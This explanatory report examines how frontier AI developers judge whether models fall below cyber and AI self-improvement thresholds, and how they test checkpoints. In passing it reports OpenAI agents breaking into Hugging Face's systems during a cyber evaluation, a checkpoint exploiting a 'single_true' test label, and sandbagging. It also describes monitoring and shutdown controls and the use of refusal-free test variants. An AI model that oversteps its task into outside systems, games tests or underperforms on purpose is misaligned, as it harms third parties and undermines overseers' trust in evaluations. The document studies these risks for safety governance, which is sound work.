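# How AI developers justify that a model falls below high-risk cyber and self-improvement thresholds

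## Background: capability thresholds and what follows from being below one

A capability threshold describes an ability that obliges a developer to add safeguards once an AI model has it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most advanced ("frontier") models, all publish such thresholds. The thresholds cover a few potentially severe dangers, including cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Before releasing a new model, the company has to decide whether the model has reached any threshold.

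Companies set thresholds in advance mostly for practical reasons. Strong safeguards take time to build, slow down research and get in the way of paying customers, so no company wants to put them on every model. But a company also cannot wait to build them until a model has done serious damage. A threshold ties these safeguards to what a model can do, so the company can release weak models without them and start preparing before a strong one arrives. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the company's thresholds in much this way, as a guide for spotting progress and planning a response. Outsiders can also hold a company to a published threshold, although the company wrote it and can change it.

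Developers use capability evaluations to measure what a model can do, as opposed to how well it behaves. In cybersecurity, for example, ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Developers run these evaluations on a checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved at one point in training. The model changes as training continues, so a score applies to the checkpoint tested, and customers will get only the final checkpoint.

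The public learns the results from a system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety decisions. OpenAI described its card for GPT-5.6, a family of models from July 2026, as a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce the models' risks before deployment. Developers can amend a card after publication. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and amended it on three later dates that month, once to correct scores from a misconfigured health evaluation.

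### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI sets out its thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, well before any OpenAI model came close to the capabilities it covers. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April 2025, covers three "Tracked Categories" of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. AI self-improvement means the ability of an AI system to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable.

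The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that helped a criminal rob one company could do real damage and still fall far short of that definition. OpenAI deals with lesser harms through its other policies, so a model below every threshold in the framework can still cause harm, and OpenAI does not claim otherwise.

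A danger must meet five criteria to become one of OpenAI's tracked categories. There must be a plausible causal route from the capability to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe in the sense just given. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Dangers that don't meet all five criteria but still worry the company go into the "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies without tying fixed obligations to them. One example is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

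Each tracked category has two thresholds. A model at High significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for example by removing the bottlenecks that now limit how many cyberattacks a criminal group can carry out. A model at Critical opens an unprecedented route to severe harm. The 2023 version of the framework also had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI dropped in 2025 because they had played no part in its decisions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the two remaining levels as thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments". In the same revision, OpenAI separated self-improvement from a broader category called "Model Autonomy" and moved political persuasion out of the framework. According to OpenAI, its o3 reasoning model was the first launched under the new rules.

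### What each level obliges OpenAI to do

The commitments differ a good deal between categories, and self-improvement has the lightest of them at High.

| Category | At High | At Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Cybersecurity | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | The same |
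| AI self-improvement | Security controls | The same |

Security controls protect the model and the company's systems from thieves and disloyal insiders. At the High standard, they include layered defences, access limited to staff who need it for their jobs, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits.

Safeguards against misuse are meant to stop customers who want to do harm. OpenAI has to show that at least one of three things blocks every plausible route to severe harm: the model reliably refuses, monitors catch the user in time, or only trustworthy people have access.

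Safeguards against misalignment address the risk that a model itself does harm its developers never intended. OpenAI can argue that the model follows human values or its instructions, that human and automated overseers would catch it, that it has no channel through which to act, or that it is not capable of carrying out tasks on its own. The last is an inability argument, which claims that a model is safe enough because it cannot do the harmful thing. So even a developer that has conceded High cyber capability may still rely on what its model cannot do.

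OpenAI requires so little at the High self-improvement threshold because it treats that level as an early warning. Reaching it suggests that AI may be starting to accelerate AI research, and by then the company wants to have made real progress on the larger safety and security investments that the Critical threshold will require. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, called the new structure more sensible than the old but objected that cybersecurity was the only category to trigger safeguards against misalignment. It also pointed out that OpenAI mostly didn't specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

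The criticism about misalignment is right about the main table of obligations, but OpenAI does mention misalignment safeguards under long-range autonomy, a research category covering the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without direction. There it lists a report on those safeguards as a potential response when a model is High in any tracked category. OpenAI also went beyond security controls when it released its first model at High self-improvement in November 2026, stepping up monitoring and alignment checks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged these measures "not nothing" but probably not enough if they were ever truly needed.

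At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. A model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous inside the company too, because an employee could misuse it or it could act on its own.

Failing to rule out a high-risk capability can slow a developer's work, as it did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical cyber capability, and it paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that many Astra workloads were still waiting. It had also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy,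 and was holding back its largest planned training run. Monitoring was using roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run resumed on 28 August. Customers were also affected. Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work at first, and OpenAI warned everyone else that its checks might interrupt legitimate tasks.

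Not all of these measures resulted from the threshold. The two-week pause followed a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents, while taking a cyber evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The monitoring also covers training of models below Critical. But the August finding led directly to the requirement that monitors watch every use of Astra with tools, and to the strictest tier of security for Astra work.

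### What a developer saves by staying below High

If a model is below High in a category, OpenAI does not have to apply the safeguards the table lists for that category. Its internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the test results, may recommend no further action. If OpenAI later makes a smaller or adjusted version of a model it found to be below High, the new version will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. Outsiders also get less information, because OpenAI promises to publish information about its safeguards only for models beyond High.

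A developer therefore saves time and money, and has less to disclose, when its model is judged to be below a threshold. The same developer also runs most of the tests and interprets the results. This is a reason to ask for the evidence behind the judgment, as one would with a factory that measures its own emissions, though it is not evidence of bad faith.

Before 2025, developers justified deployment almost entirely by their models' lack of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that its models' own limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the tracked areas. The Hugging Face incident shows how such confidence can fail. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model that escaped was not being monitored because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki,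 the company had underestimated what it could do. This was a decision about monitoring, not a formal threshold verdict, but a wrong verdict would involve the same mistake of omitting a protection because the company thought the model less capable than it was.

The effect of finding a model below a threshold depends on its level in the other categories. If a model is at Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI has to secure it heavily anyway, so finding it below High for self-improvement removes very few requirements. If the model is below High in every other category, the same finding would leave it with none of the framework's safeguards. OpenAI has also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also judge that overall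 risk does not meaningfully rise, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

### Reached, not reached, and not possible to rule out

After testing a model, a developer can conclude that the model has reached the threshold, that it has not, or that the evidence is insufficient to tell. A finding that the model has not reached the threshold, together with the evidence for it, is called a rule-out.

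The April 2025 framework has no outcome for lasting doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can determine that it has, determine that it has not, or recommend deeper research, which postpones the answer. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement about Astra fit none of these options. The company said that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability, and it tightened security and paused work on that basis without waiting for a firmer result, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. By 1 September, after more tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them, OpenAI had concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

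In the earlier GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" the three models as High in cybersecurity, which leaves open whether they are High. This is a precautionary designation, meaning that the developer treats a model as having reached a threshold because it cannot show that it has not. OpenAI stated outright in the same card that none of the three reached High in self-improvement.

Stating flatly that a model is below High needs more support than treating it as High, because a company that wrongly treats a model as High spends money on unnecessary safeguards, while one that wrongly rules High out leaves a dangerous model without them. Although OpenAI was unsure whether Astra was High, it acted much as it would have if it had been certain, so only ruling High out brings the savings described above.

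### The newest models and the unfinished revision

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. It rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in the biological and chemical category, according to the verdicts quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It also rated Astra, but not Sol, High in self-improvement, and Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released outside the company.

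OpenAI's leading models do not currently count as below the cybersecurity threshold. For self-improvement, it is still an open question whether models like Sol fall below the High threshold and whether models like Astra fall below the Critical one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section of evaluations for High self-improvement but no such section for Critical.

The framework behind these verdicts is overdue for revision by OpenAI's own standard. In April 2025 the company wrote that it had no model at Critical and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was suspected of reaching Critical, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its new safeguards together across training and deployment. It released Astra as a Critical model about two weeks later. No third version of the framework appears to have come out by early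 December 2026, and the GPT-6.2 verdicts still use the categories and levels of April 2025.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said then that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". On 18 November it described its safeguards at the research, internal deployment and external deployment stages. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that training now runs without an internet connection, that work stops automatically if monitors detect a model reaching the network, and that staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

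These controls are concrete, and they may well be what OpenAI would write into a Critical standard. But the framework still lists detailed security practices only for High. For Critical, it requires OpenAI to halt development until the company has specified a standard. OpenAI evidently thinks it has done enough to continue, since it paused some of the work on Astra, strengthened its controls, and judged the remaining risk low enough for release. An outsider who wants to check that judgement has to piece the standard together from blog posts and system cards.

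## What a model must be able to do to reach each threshold

OpenAI defined each of its thresholds in a sentence or two, so whether a model reaches one can depend on how the company interprets a single word. This matters most for models near a threshold.

### High cybersecurity

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The framework names two ways to do this. The model can automate whole attacks, which OpenAI calls "end-to-end" operations, on targets that are "reasonably hardened", or it can automate the work of finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities.

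An end-to-end operation runs from the first break-in to the attacker's goal, such as stealing files or halting a production line. The attacker has to gain a foothold, take over more powerful accounts, move between machines and avoid notice. A model has not automated the operation if it does each of these well when a person sets up the task but can't get from one to the next on its own. Testers can check this by giving the model one instruction and access to a realistic copy of a company network, then letting it work without further help.

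A hardened system is one whose owner has protected it against attack, for example by installing security updates, restricting accounts and watching for intruders. OpenAI does not specify how much of this makes a target "reasonably" hardened. A company with current software and a monitoring service probably qualifies, and a home router with its factory password probably doesn't, but many networks fall between the two. Testers therefore partly decide what counts when they choose the test network's defenses. If they leave out monitoring, the model can succeed without avoiding detection, so its success is weaker evidence that it can attack a hardened target. A model that fails against stronger defenses than most companies have could still be at High.

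A model can also qualify as High through vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code that uses it. A model that found useful flaws in common software and wrote working exploits for them without help would be High even if it couldn't navigate a real network or complete a whole operation. "Operationally relevant" presumably excludes flaws that appear only in training exercises or that gain an attacker nothing. To show that a model meets this threshold, evaluators need an exploit that works on a version of the software people run and an expert's opinion that attackers would want it.

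Both alternatives follow the word "including", so read literally they are examples, and a model could also be High because it removes some other bottleneck. OpenAI's description of the associated risk supports this broad reading, since the company worries that automation will increase the volume of existing attacks enough to upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Ruling out only the two examples would not settle whether a model removes other bottlenecks.

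*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and objected to the word "automating", because AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it can replace them. Suppose a model triples what a skilled criminal can do in a week, while the criminal still makes every decision. The model hasn't automated any operation from start to finish, yet there could be three times as many attacks. The objection is right if OpenAI treats the threshold's two alternatives as a complete list, but if the company treats them as examples, it can still rate such a model High.

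OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) later described the High level differently, as the ability to "develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists.

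The December wording is looser about operations, because the model only has to assist with them, so one that helps a criminal would probably qualify. But it is stricter about exploits, which must use unknown flaws, work remotely and succeed against well-defended systems. A model that automatically exploits known flaws that owners have not fixed could be High under the April 2025 framework without meeting the exploit part of the December description. The framework is the formal document, but a reader of a system card cannot tell which description the reviewers used.

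### Critical cybersecurity

A model can also reach Critical in two ways. It can find zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working exploits "of all severity levels", using tools but no human help. Or it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies" for attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that either is sufficient.

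At this level, the model must find unknown flaws in many targets, and those targets must be hardened, not just "reasonably" hardened. Read literally, "of all severity levels" would exclude a model that found only the most dangerous flaws. The sensible interpretation is that the model can develop even the most severe exploits.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI judged to be Critical. OpenAI explained in plain language that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This summary leaves out the severity levels and the word "critical". OpenAI's experts had tested Astra on widely used software, including a browser and the core of an operating system, and OpenAI chose a broad reading of "critical" that covers such software. A good argument for this reading is that hospitals and power companies run many of the same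 browsers and operating systems as everyone else. It is also the more cautious reading, since someone who wanted to keep the model below the threshold could have argued that a browser is not critical in the way that a power station's controls are.

The same case shows how much depends on the meaning of "hardened". OpenAI disclosed in Astra's system card that the model's first successful attack on the browser was against a build that lacked some of the public version's protections. The company then had Astra adapt the attack to the official stable release, and the attack succeeded again. But the outside security lab Irregular, which found that Astra could break into browsers, phones and cloud databases, saw no successful attack on "fully hardened targets". Both results can be true because "hardened" can describe either an ordinary release with its standard protections or a system in its most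 locked-down configuration. OpenAI evidently did not require the most locked-down configuration.

OpenAI also had to decide what counts as human intervention. In these tests, the experts could supervise Astra for safety and confirm its results, but they could not offer ideas or steer its research. They did supply the source code and tools, and they told the model to try again on the stable release. OpenAI therefore does not count preparing the work or setting the goal as intervention, as long as the model does the expert thinking.

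To reach Critical through novel strategies, a model must carry out a new kind of attack, so one that ran a standard ransomware operation against a hardened bank from start to finish would be High but not Critical on this ground. OpenAI's examples of novelty are operations that use new zero-days or new methods of command and control (the channels through which attackers direct the machines they have taken over). The company considers these the most serious threat because defenders cannot predict them. To test for this ability, evaluators could give a model only a goal on a well-defended network, then ask experienced investigators whether they had seen its method of attack before. The investigators might well disagree, because most attacks combine known techniques, and a new combination may or may not count as a new strategy.

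*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the Critical cyber threshold as "extremely high". That description is accurate if "many", "all severity levels" and "critical systems" are read strictly. But OpenAI judged that a model had reached the threshold less than a year and a half after publishing the current wording, partly because the model was very capable and partly because the company did not insist on the strict reading.

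### High self-improvement

A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. The cyber thresholds concern what a model can do against a target, which testers can observe directly. Impact also depends on how many of OpenAI's researchers use the model, how much computing power they can use to run it, and how much of their work it can help with. A very capable model that nobody has started using has no impact yet, so OpenAI has to estimate the impact it would have.

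OpenAI does not specify whether "every" researcher must benefit or whether only the total benefit counts. A researcher who optimises code for new chips may gain the equivalent of two assistants, while one who works mostly with pen and paper may gain almost nothing. The total is the more natural interpretation, because otherwise any model could stay below High just because it didn't help a few theorists.

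The choice of a research engineer as the yardstick matters more. Research engineers write the code for experiments, run them and find out why they failed, while research scientists, roughly speaking, decide which experiments are worth running. A model can therefore reach the High threshold without any talent for choosing research questions. But a good mid-career engineer can take a vague request, work on it for a week, ask colleagues for missing information and remember a month later what they learned, so a model that does well on short, fully specified coding problems may still be a poor substitute.

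Because OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2024, all the help that researchers have gained since then counts, and the threshold gets easier to reach over time. If the company instead measured every model against researchers who already had the previous one, a long series of modest improvements might never amount to High. But a fixed baseline makes the comparison harder over time, because OpenAI's researchers no longer work as they did in 2024, and an employee who joined in 2026 has no earlier record at the company to compare with.

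The most direct evidence would come from an experiment in which OpenAI randomly assigned similar research projects to people with the new model, people with a skilled human engineer, and people with only the tools of 2024, then compared what each group finished. This would be slow and expensive. Coding tests and staff surveys are much cheaper, but they measure only part of what an assistant contributes.

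*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for self-improvement "not too high" and says that models below it "aren't scary in this category". The words "in this category" matter because the older "Model Autonomy" category also covered a model's ability to act for long periods without direction, copy itself and resist shutdown. In 2025 OpenAI moved these abilities to its research categories, explaining that it measures them with different tests and that its account of how they would cause harm was not yet mature. As a result, a model that could copy itself onto other companies' computers could now be below High in self-improvement.

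### Critical self-improvement

Critical means that the model is "capable of recursively self improving", which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generation of progress in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is a step like that from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

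*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, argued that the lagging indicator comes too late. At five times the 2024 pace, three months would bring 15 months' worth of progress, or about three generations of models, and six months would bring two and a half years' worth, or six generations. The critique estimated that about three years' worth of progress would occur before the threshold takes effect, which would take a little over seven months at that speed. OpenAI has not said how many months "several" is, but even on the shortest plausible reading, it would have built multiple new generations of models before it could be sure that the first of them was Critical.

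The critique also pointed out that OpenAI has no definition of a "generational improvement" and no scale for comparing releases. It proposed instead a limit on the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Development would stop once an independent body measured a time horizon of two months. This limit would be much easier to check, but a model might complete two-month programming projects without being any good at deciding what to research.

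The leading indicator would catch the danger earlier if OpenAI had explained what "superhuman" means. An agent might have better ideas than the best scientists, or it might have ordinary ideas fifty times as fast, which could be enough to transform a laboratory. One reasonable test would give the agent and several leading scientists the same open research problems and computing budget, and have other scientists judge the results without knowing who produced them. OpenAI would still have to decide whether the agent must beat the average researcher or the best.

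The lagging indicator also requires that the model *cause* the faster progress. A new data centre or more hiring could also speed up research, and OpenAI gives no method for separating these effects. There is also no level between High and Critical, so a model that made AI research three times faster would have the same rating as one that only just matched a good assistant.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

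Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has no formal threshold for cyberattacks. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that could sabotage important work, and automated research. Hacking ability could contribute to sabotage, but the sabotage threshold depends on how much people rely on the system and what it can access, so a model could be an excellent hacker without meeting it. Anthropic says the policy covers only catastrophic risks and that it addresses other concerns elsewhere, including in its usage policy.

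The threshold for automated research extends in principle to fields such as energy and weapons development, but for now Anthropic tests only AI research. It will consider the threshold met if its models could "fully substitute" for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. To meet the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation is responsible for a substantial part of the increase, and that the trend will lead to still greater acceleration.

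Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress more precisely than OpenAI does. If developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods in a normal year, the combined gain is a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, and because the gains multiply, the factor would be 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic stresses that doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

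Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in March 2025 into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatic acceleration. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross the lower level, called AI R&D-4, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, the company rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the entry-level threshold and defined the remaining one as a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers were unsure whether this meant overall progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant overall progress.

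The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which AI makes research much faster but something else, such as a shortage of computing power, slows it down by the same amount, so overall progress stays steady. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might simply continue and the threshold is supposed to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. The argument is reasonable, but if the shortage ended, progress could jump suddenly at a company that had not crossed its own threshold the week before. Because expected acceleration also counts, Anthropic would have to have foreseen the jump.

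### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It identifies the main ways a model could contribute to severe harm, then defines each level as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to do so. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the current text, dates the first version to May 2024 and counts three revisions since. When it announced the third version, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened the definitions to identify the most critical threats.

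The cyber level in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is short and general. A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift means the help a model gives attackers beyond what they could manage without generative AI. The definition does not mention automation, hardened targets or unknown flaws, so a model that only assists human criminals can qualify if the extra harm would be severe. This avoids the objection to OpenAI's word "automating", but no single test result can establish whether a model has reached the level. Evaluators have to estimate who would use the model, how many more attacks would succeed, and how much damage those attacks would do.

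AI research has two levels, acceleration and automation. A model is at the acceleration level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development", making progress substantially faster than historical rates. Under this wording, a new model cannot reach the level until someone has used it for that work. A model is at the automation level if it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities", at roughly the same total cost. "Any team" could mean a single team or every team, and a model that could replace only one small group of engineers would qualify only on the first reading.

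Google DeepMind has an advantage in measuring these levels for AI research. It expects that no one else will put much more effort into using its models for this work than it does, so it may use its own rate of progress as evidence. In cybersecurity, by contrast, a determined attacker may get more out of a model than the company's testers did.

In April 2026 the company also introduced "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but less than severe. One of these covers models that can understand their situation and evade basic oversight. The company set none for cybersecurity, so no lower level applies to a model that makes attacks somewhat worse.

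### How the same model fares at each company

A model can be above one company's threshold and below another's even if both companies assess it correctly. The table applies the three sets of thresholds to five imaginary models.

| Imaginary model | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes skilled attackers far more productive but cannot attack alone | Unclear under the framework; probably High as described in December 2025 | No cyber threshold | Reaches the cyber level if the extra harm is severe |
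| Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems alone | Critical | No cyber threshold | Very probably reaches the cyber level |
| Helps every researcher as much as a good engineer would, while overall AI progress stays steady | High | Below | Below |
| Doubles the fastest earlier rate of AI progress, with more acceleration likely | Probably High; too slow for Critical's fivefold test | Reached | Probably reaches the acceleration level |
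| Could replace all research staff at four times their cost, but nobody has used it yet | Critical only if it counts as superhuman | Reached | Too expensive for the automation level and unused, so below both |

The cost limits explain the last row. Anthropic allows a model to cost up to five times as much as human staff, Google DeepMind requires roughly equal cost, and OpenAI sets no limit. The fourth row differs because Anthropic uses a factor of two and OpenAI a factor of five. The third row is probably the most relevant to current models. OpenAI designed its High level as an early warning, and the other two companies have no equivalent for a model that is only a very good assistant. A model that OpenAI rates High could therefore be as capable as one that Anthropic says is below its own threshold.

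### A model that can breach only weak networks

Suppose a model can break into thousands of small businesses, schools and clinics without help because their software is old and their passwords are poor. It fails to break into any organisation with current software and competent security staff.

This model is below Critical, since both routes to that level require hardened targets. It also doesn't reach High by automating operations, because that route requires "reasonably hardened" targets. Whether it reaches High by automating vulnerability discovery depends on what "discovery" means. Attackers usually get into weak networks through publicly known flaws that the owner hasn't fixed. The model qualifies if discovery includes finding which of these flaws a particular network has, since it does this automatically and the flaws are relevant to attackers, but not if discovery means finding a flaw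 that no one knew about. OpenAI specified zero-days for Critical but not for High, which favours the broader meaning.

The general condition about bottlenecks also applies. A criminal gang that attacks small organisations may be limited mainly by how few skilled people it has, and this model would remove that limit. To rule out High, a developer would therefore need to estimate how many more successful attacks the gang could carry out with the model. Showing that the model fails against better-defended targets would not be enough.

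The total harm would matter too, because the framework covers only severe harm, which for financial losses means hundreds of billions of dollars. If each victim lost $100,000, it would take two million victims to reach $200 billion. That is a very large campaign even for a model that runs continuously, and defenders would respond long before it was complete. A developer could defend a verdict below High on these grounds, but the verdict would depend more on an estimate about criminals and defenders than on the model itself. At Google DeepMind, the same estimate would directly determine whether the model reached the threshold.

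### A model that writes the code but chooses no experiments

Suppose a model writes most of a laboratory's code, but people still choose every experiment and interpret the results. The model cannot replace research scientists, so it does not meet Anthropic's test, which requires full substitution, or OpenAI's leading indicator, which is a superhuman scientist. It could reach Google DeepMind's automation level only if automating one team is enough to qualify and the laboratory has a team that only writes code.

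A model could still cross a threshold by speeding up progress, but this is hard. If coding takes up a fraction *f* of a research project's time and the model reduces that time to zero, the project takes 1 − *f* as long as before, a speed-up of 1/(1 − *f*). Coding would have to take half of all project time for research to become twice as fast, and four fifths for it to become five times as fast. The calculation is crude, since faster coding may also let researchers try more ideas at once. But the remaining time includes waiting for experiments to run, which a better programmer can shorten only in part. Anthropic's threshold of doubling the pace of progress is harder still to reach, because it applies to AI as a whole, and twice as many finished projects may not bring twice the progress.

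OpenAI's High threshold is much easier for this model to reach. Research engineers don't usually choose the experiments, so the model's inability to choose them doesn't count against it. To reach the threshold, the model must help each researcher as much as a good engineer would. The share of code it writes is weak evidence of this. A model can write 90% of a laboratory's code and save little time if researchers have to check every line, or if much of the code is for minor tools that no one would have bothered to write in 2024. Better evidence would be how long researchers now take to get from an idea to a reliable result, compared with 2024, and how often they still have to fix the model's work.

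## Choosing which version of the model to test and how hard to push it

After deciding what a threshold means, a developer has to choose which version of the model to test, because the model keeps changing until shortly before release. The developer can test an early, near-final or final checkpoint, and the released product may differ from all three. The developer also chooses the test conditions, such as how long the model may work and which tools it has. Elicitation is the effort to bring out everything a model can do, and a capable model can score low if elicitation is poor.

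SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the model's behaviour changed in the weeks before its release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, got access to the model on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. It received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused to help evade the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The model's knowledge presumably stayed much the same, but anyone testing that knowledge with the second variant would have recorded only refusals.

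### Early, near-final and final checkpoints

The final checkpoint is the obvious one to test because it is the version developers release. A model can become more capable late in training, and training meant to improve its programming can also make it better at hacking. Testing an earlier checkpoint would miss these gains.

But a developer that waits for the final checkpoint has little time left to act on what it finds. OpenAI issued its August warning about Astra after only a few days of tests, which left it almost four weeks before release to gather more evidence and strengthen its safeguards. A test just before release would also come too late for the Critical threshold, which applies during development. When a model might pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI promises to apply the framework to a suitable checkpoint during development.

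Early runs can also expose faults in the test itself. In one biology test, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told that only one does. OpenAI found that some interim checkpoints had worked this out from a label in the test software containing "single_true". This was one reason OpenAI retired the test.

If an early version of a model can break into a hardened browser, the final version almost certainly can too, because later training rarely removes such a skill, though it may teach the model to refuse. An early failure is weaker evidence, because the model may gain the skill later in training. A developer can therefore use an early test to warn that a model may reach a threshold, but it needs to test a late version to conclude that the model doesn't.

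Before release, OpenAI runs a set of automated evaluations on every model its framework covers. It also has slower "deep dives", which include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. A developer can run a deep dive on an earlier checkpoint, then run the automated tests on both that checkpoint and the final one. If the scores match, the experts' conclusion probably holds for the final version. But a match means little if both versions score near the maximum, because the tests can then no longer measure an improvement.

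Frequent releases leave developers little time for slow studies. Between 9 July and 17 November 2026, OpenAI published safety information about new or updated models on at least seven dates, or roughly every three weeks. For example, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) appeared on 7 October, and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, followed on 26 October.

OpenAI has sometimes tested a checkpoint that was close to final instead of the final one. For the versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna that it released on 6 August, OpenAI ran its cyber tests on "near-final, representative checkpoints" and reported no cyber results for the final ones. It said it had added no new training designed to advance cyber capabilities in between. This is a reasonable shortcut for a small update, but it doesn't rule out gains from training with other aims. A late round of training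 in ordinary programming, or in persisting with long tasks, might also make a model a better hacker. OpenAI could have checked for this by rerunning a few automated tests on the final checkpoints. It ran no self-improvement tests on the August versions and relied on their similarity to the July ones.

The July and August versions of Sol scored similarly. On OpenAI's internal hacking challenges, the July version scored 96.7% and the August version 97.06%. On questions about correcting laboratory procedures, they scored 43.5% and 44.14%. The update therefore seems to have changed little, although the hacking challenges were too easy by then to reveal much improvement. From 6 August, "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant the August version in ChatGPT but the July version in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, so customers who wanted to look up the evidence had to know which version they were using.

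### Getting past refusals

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and on a capability test a refusal looks like a failure. An attacker may find a way around the refusals, so the developer needs to know what the model could do without them. OpenAI aims to test a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which may mean making a separate variant. Testers call such variants "helpful-only" or "railfree".

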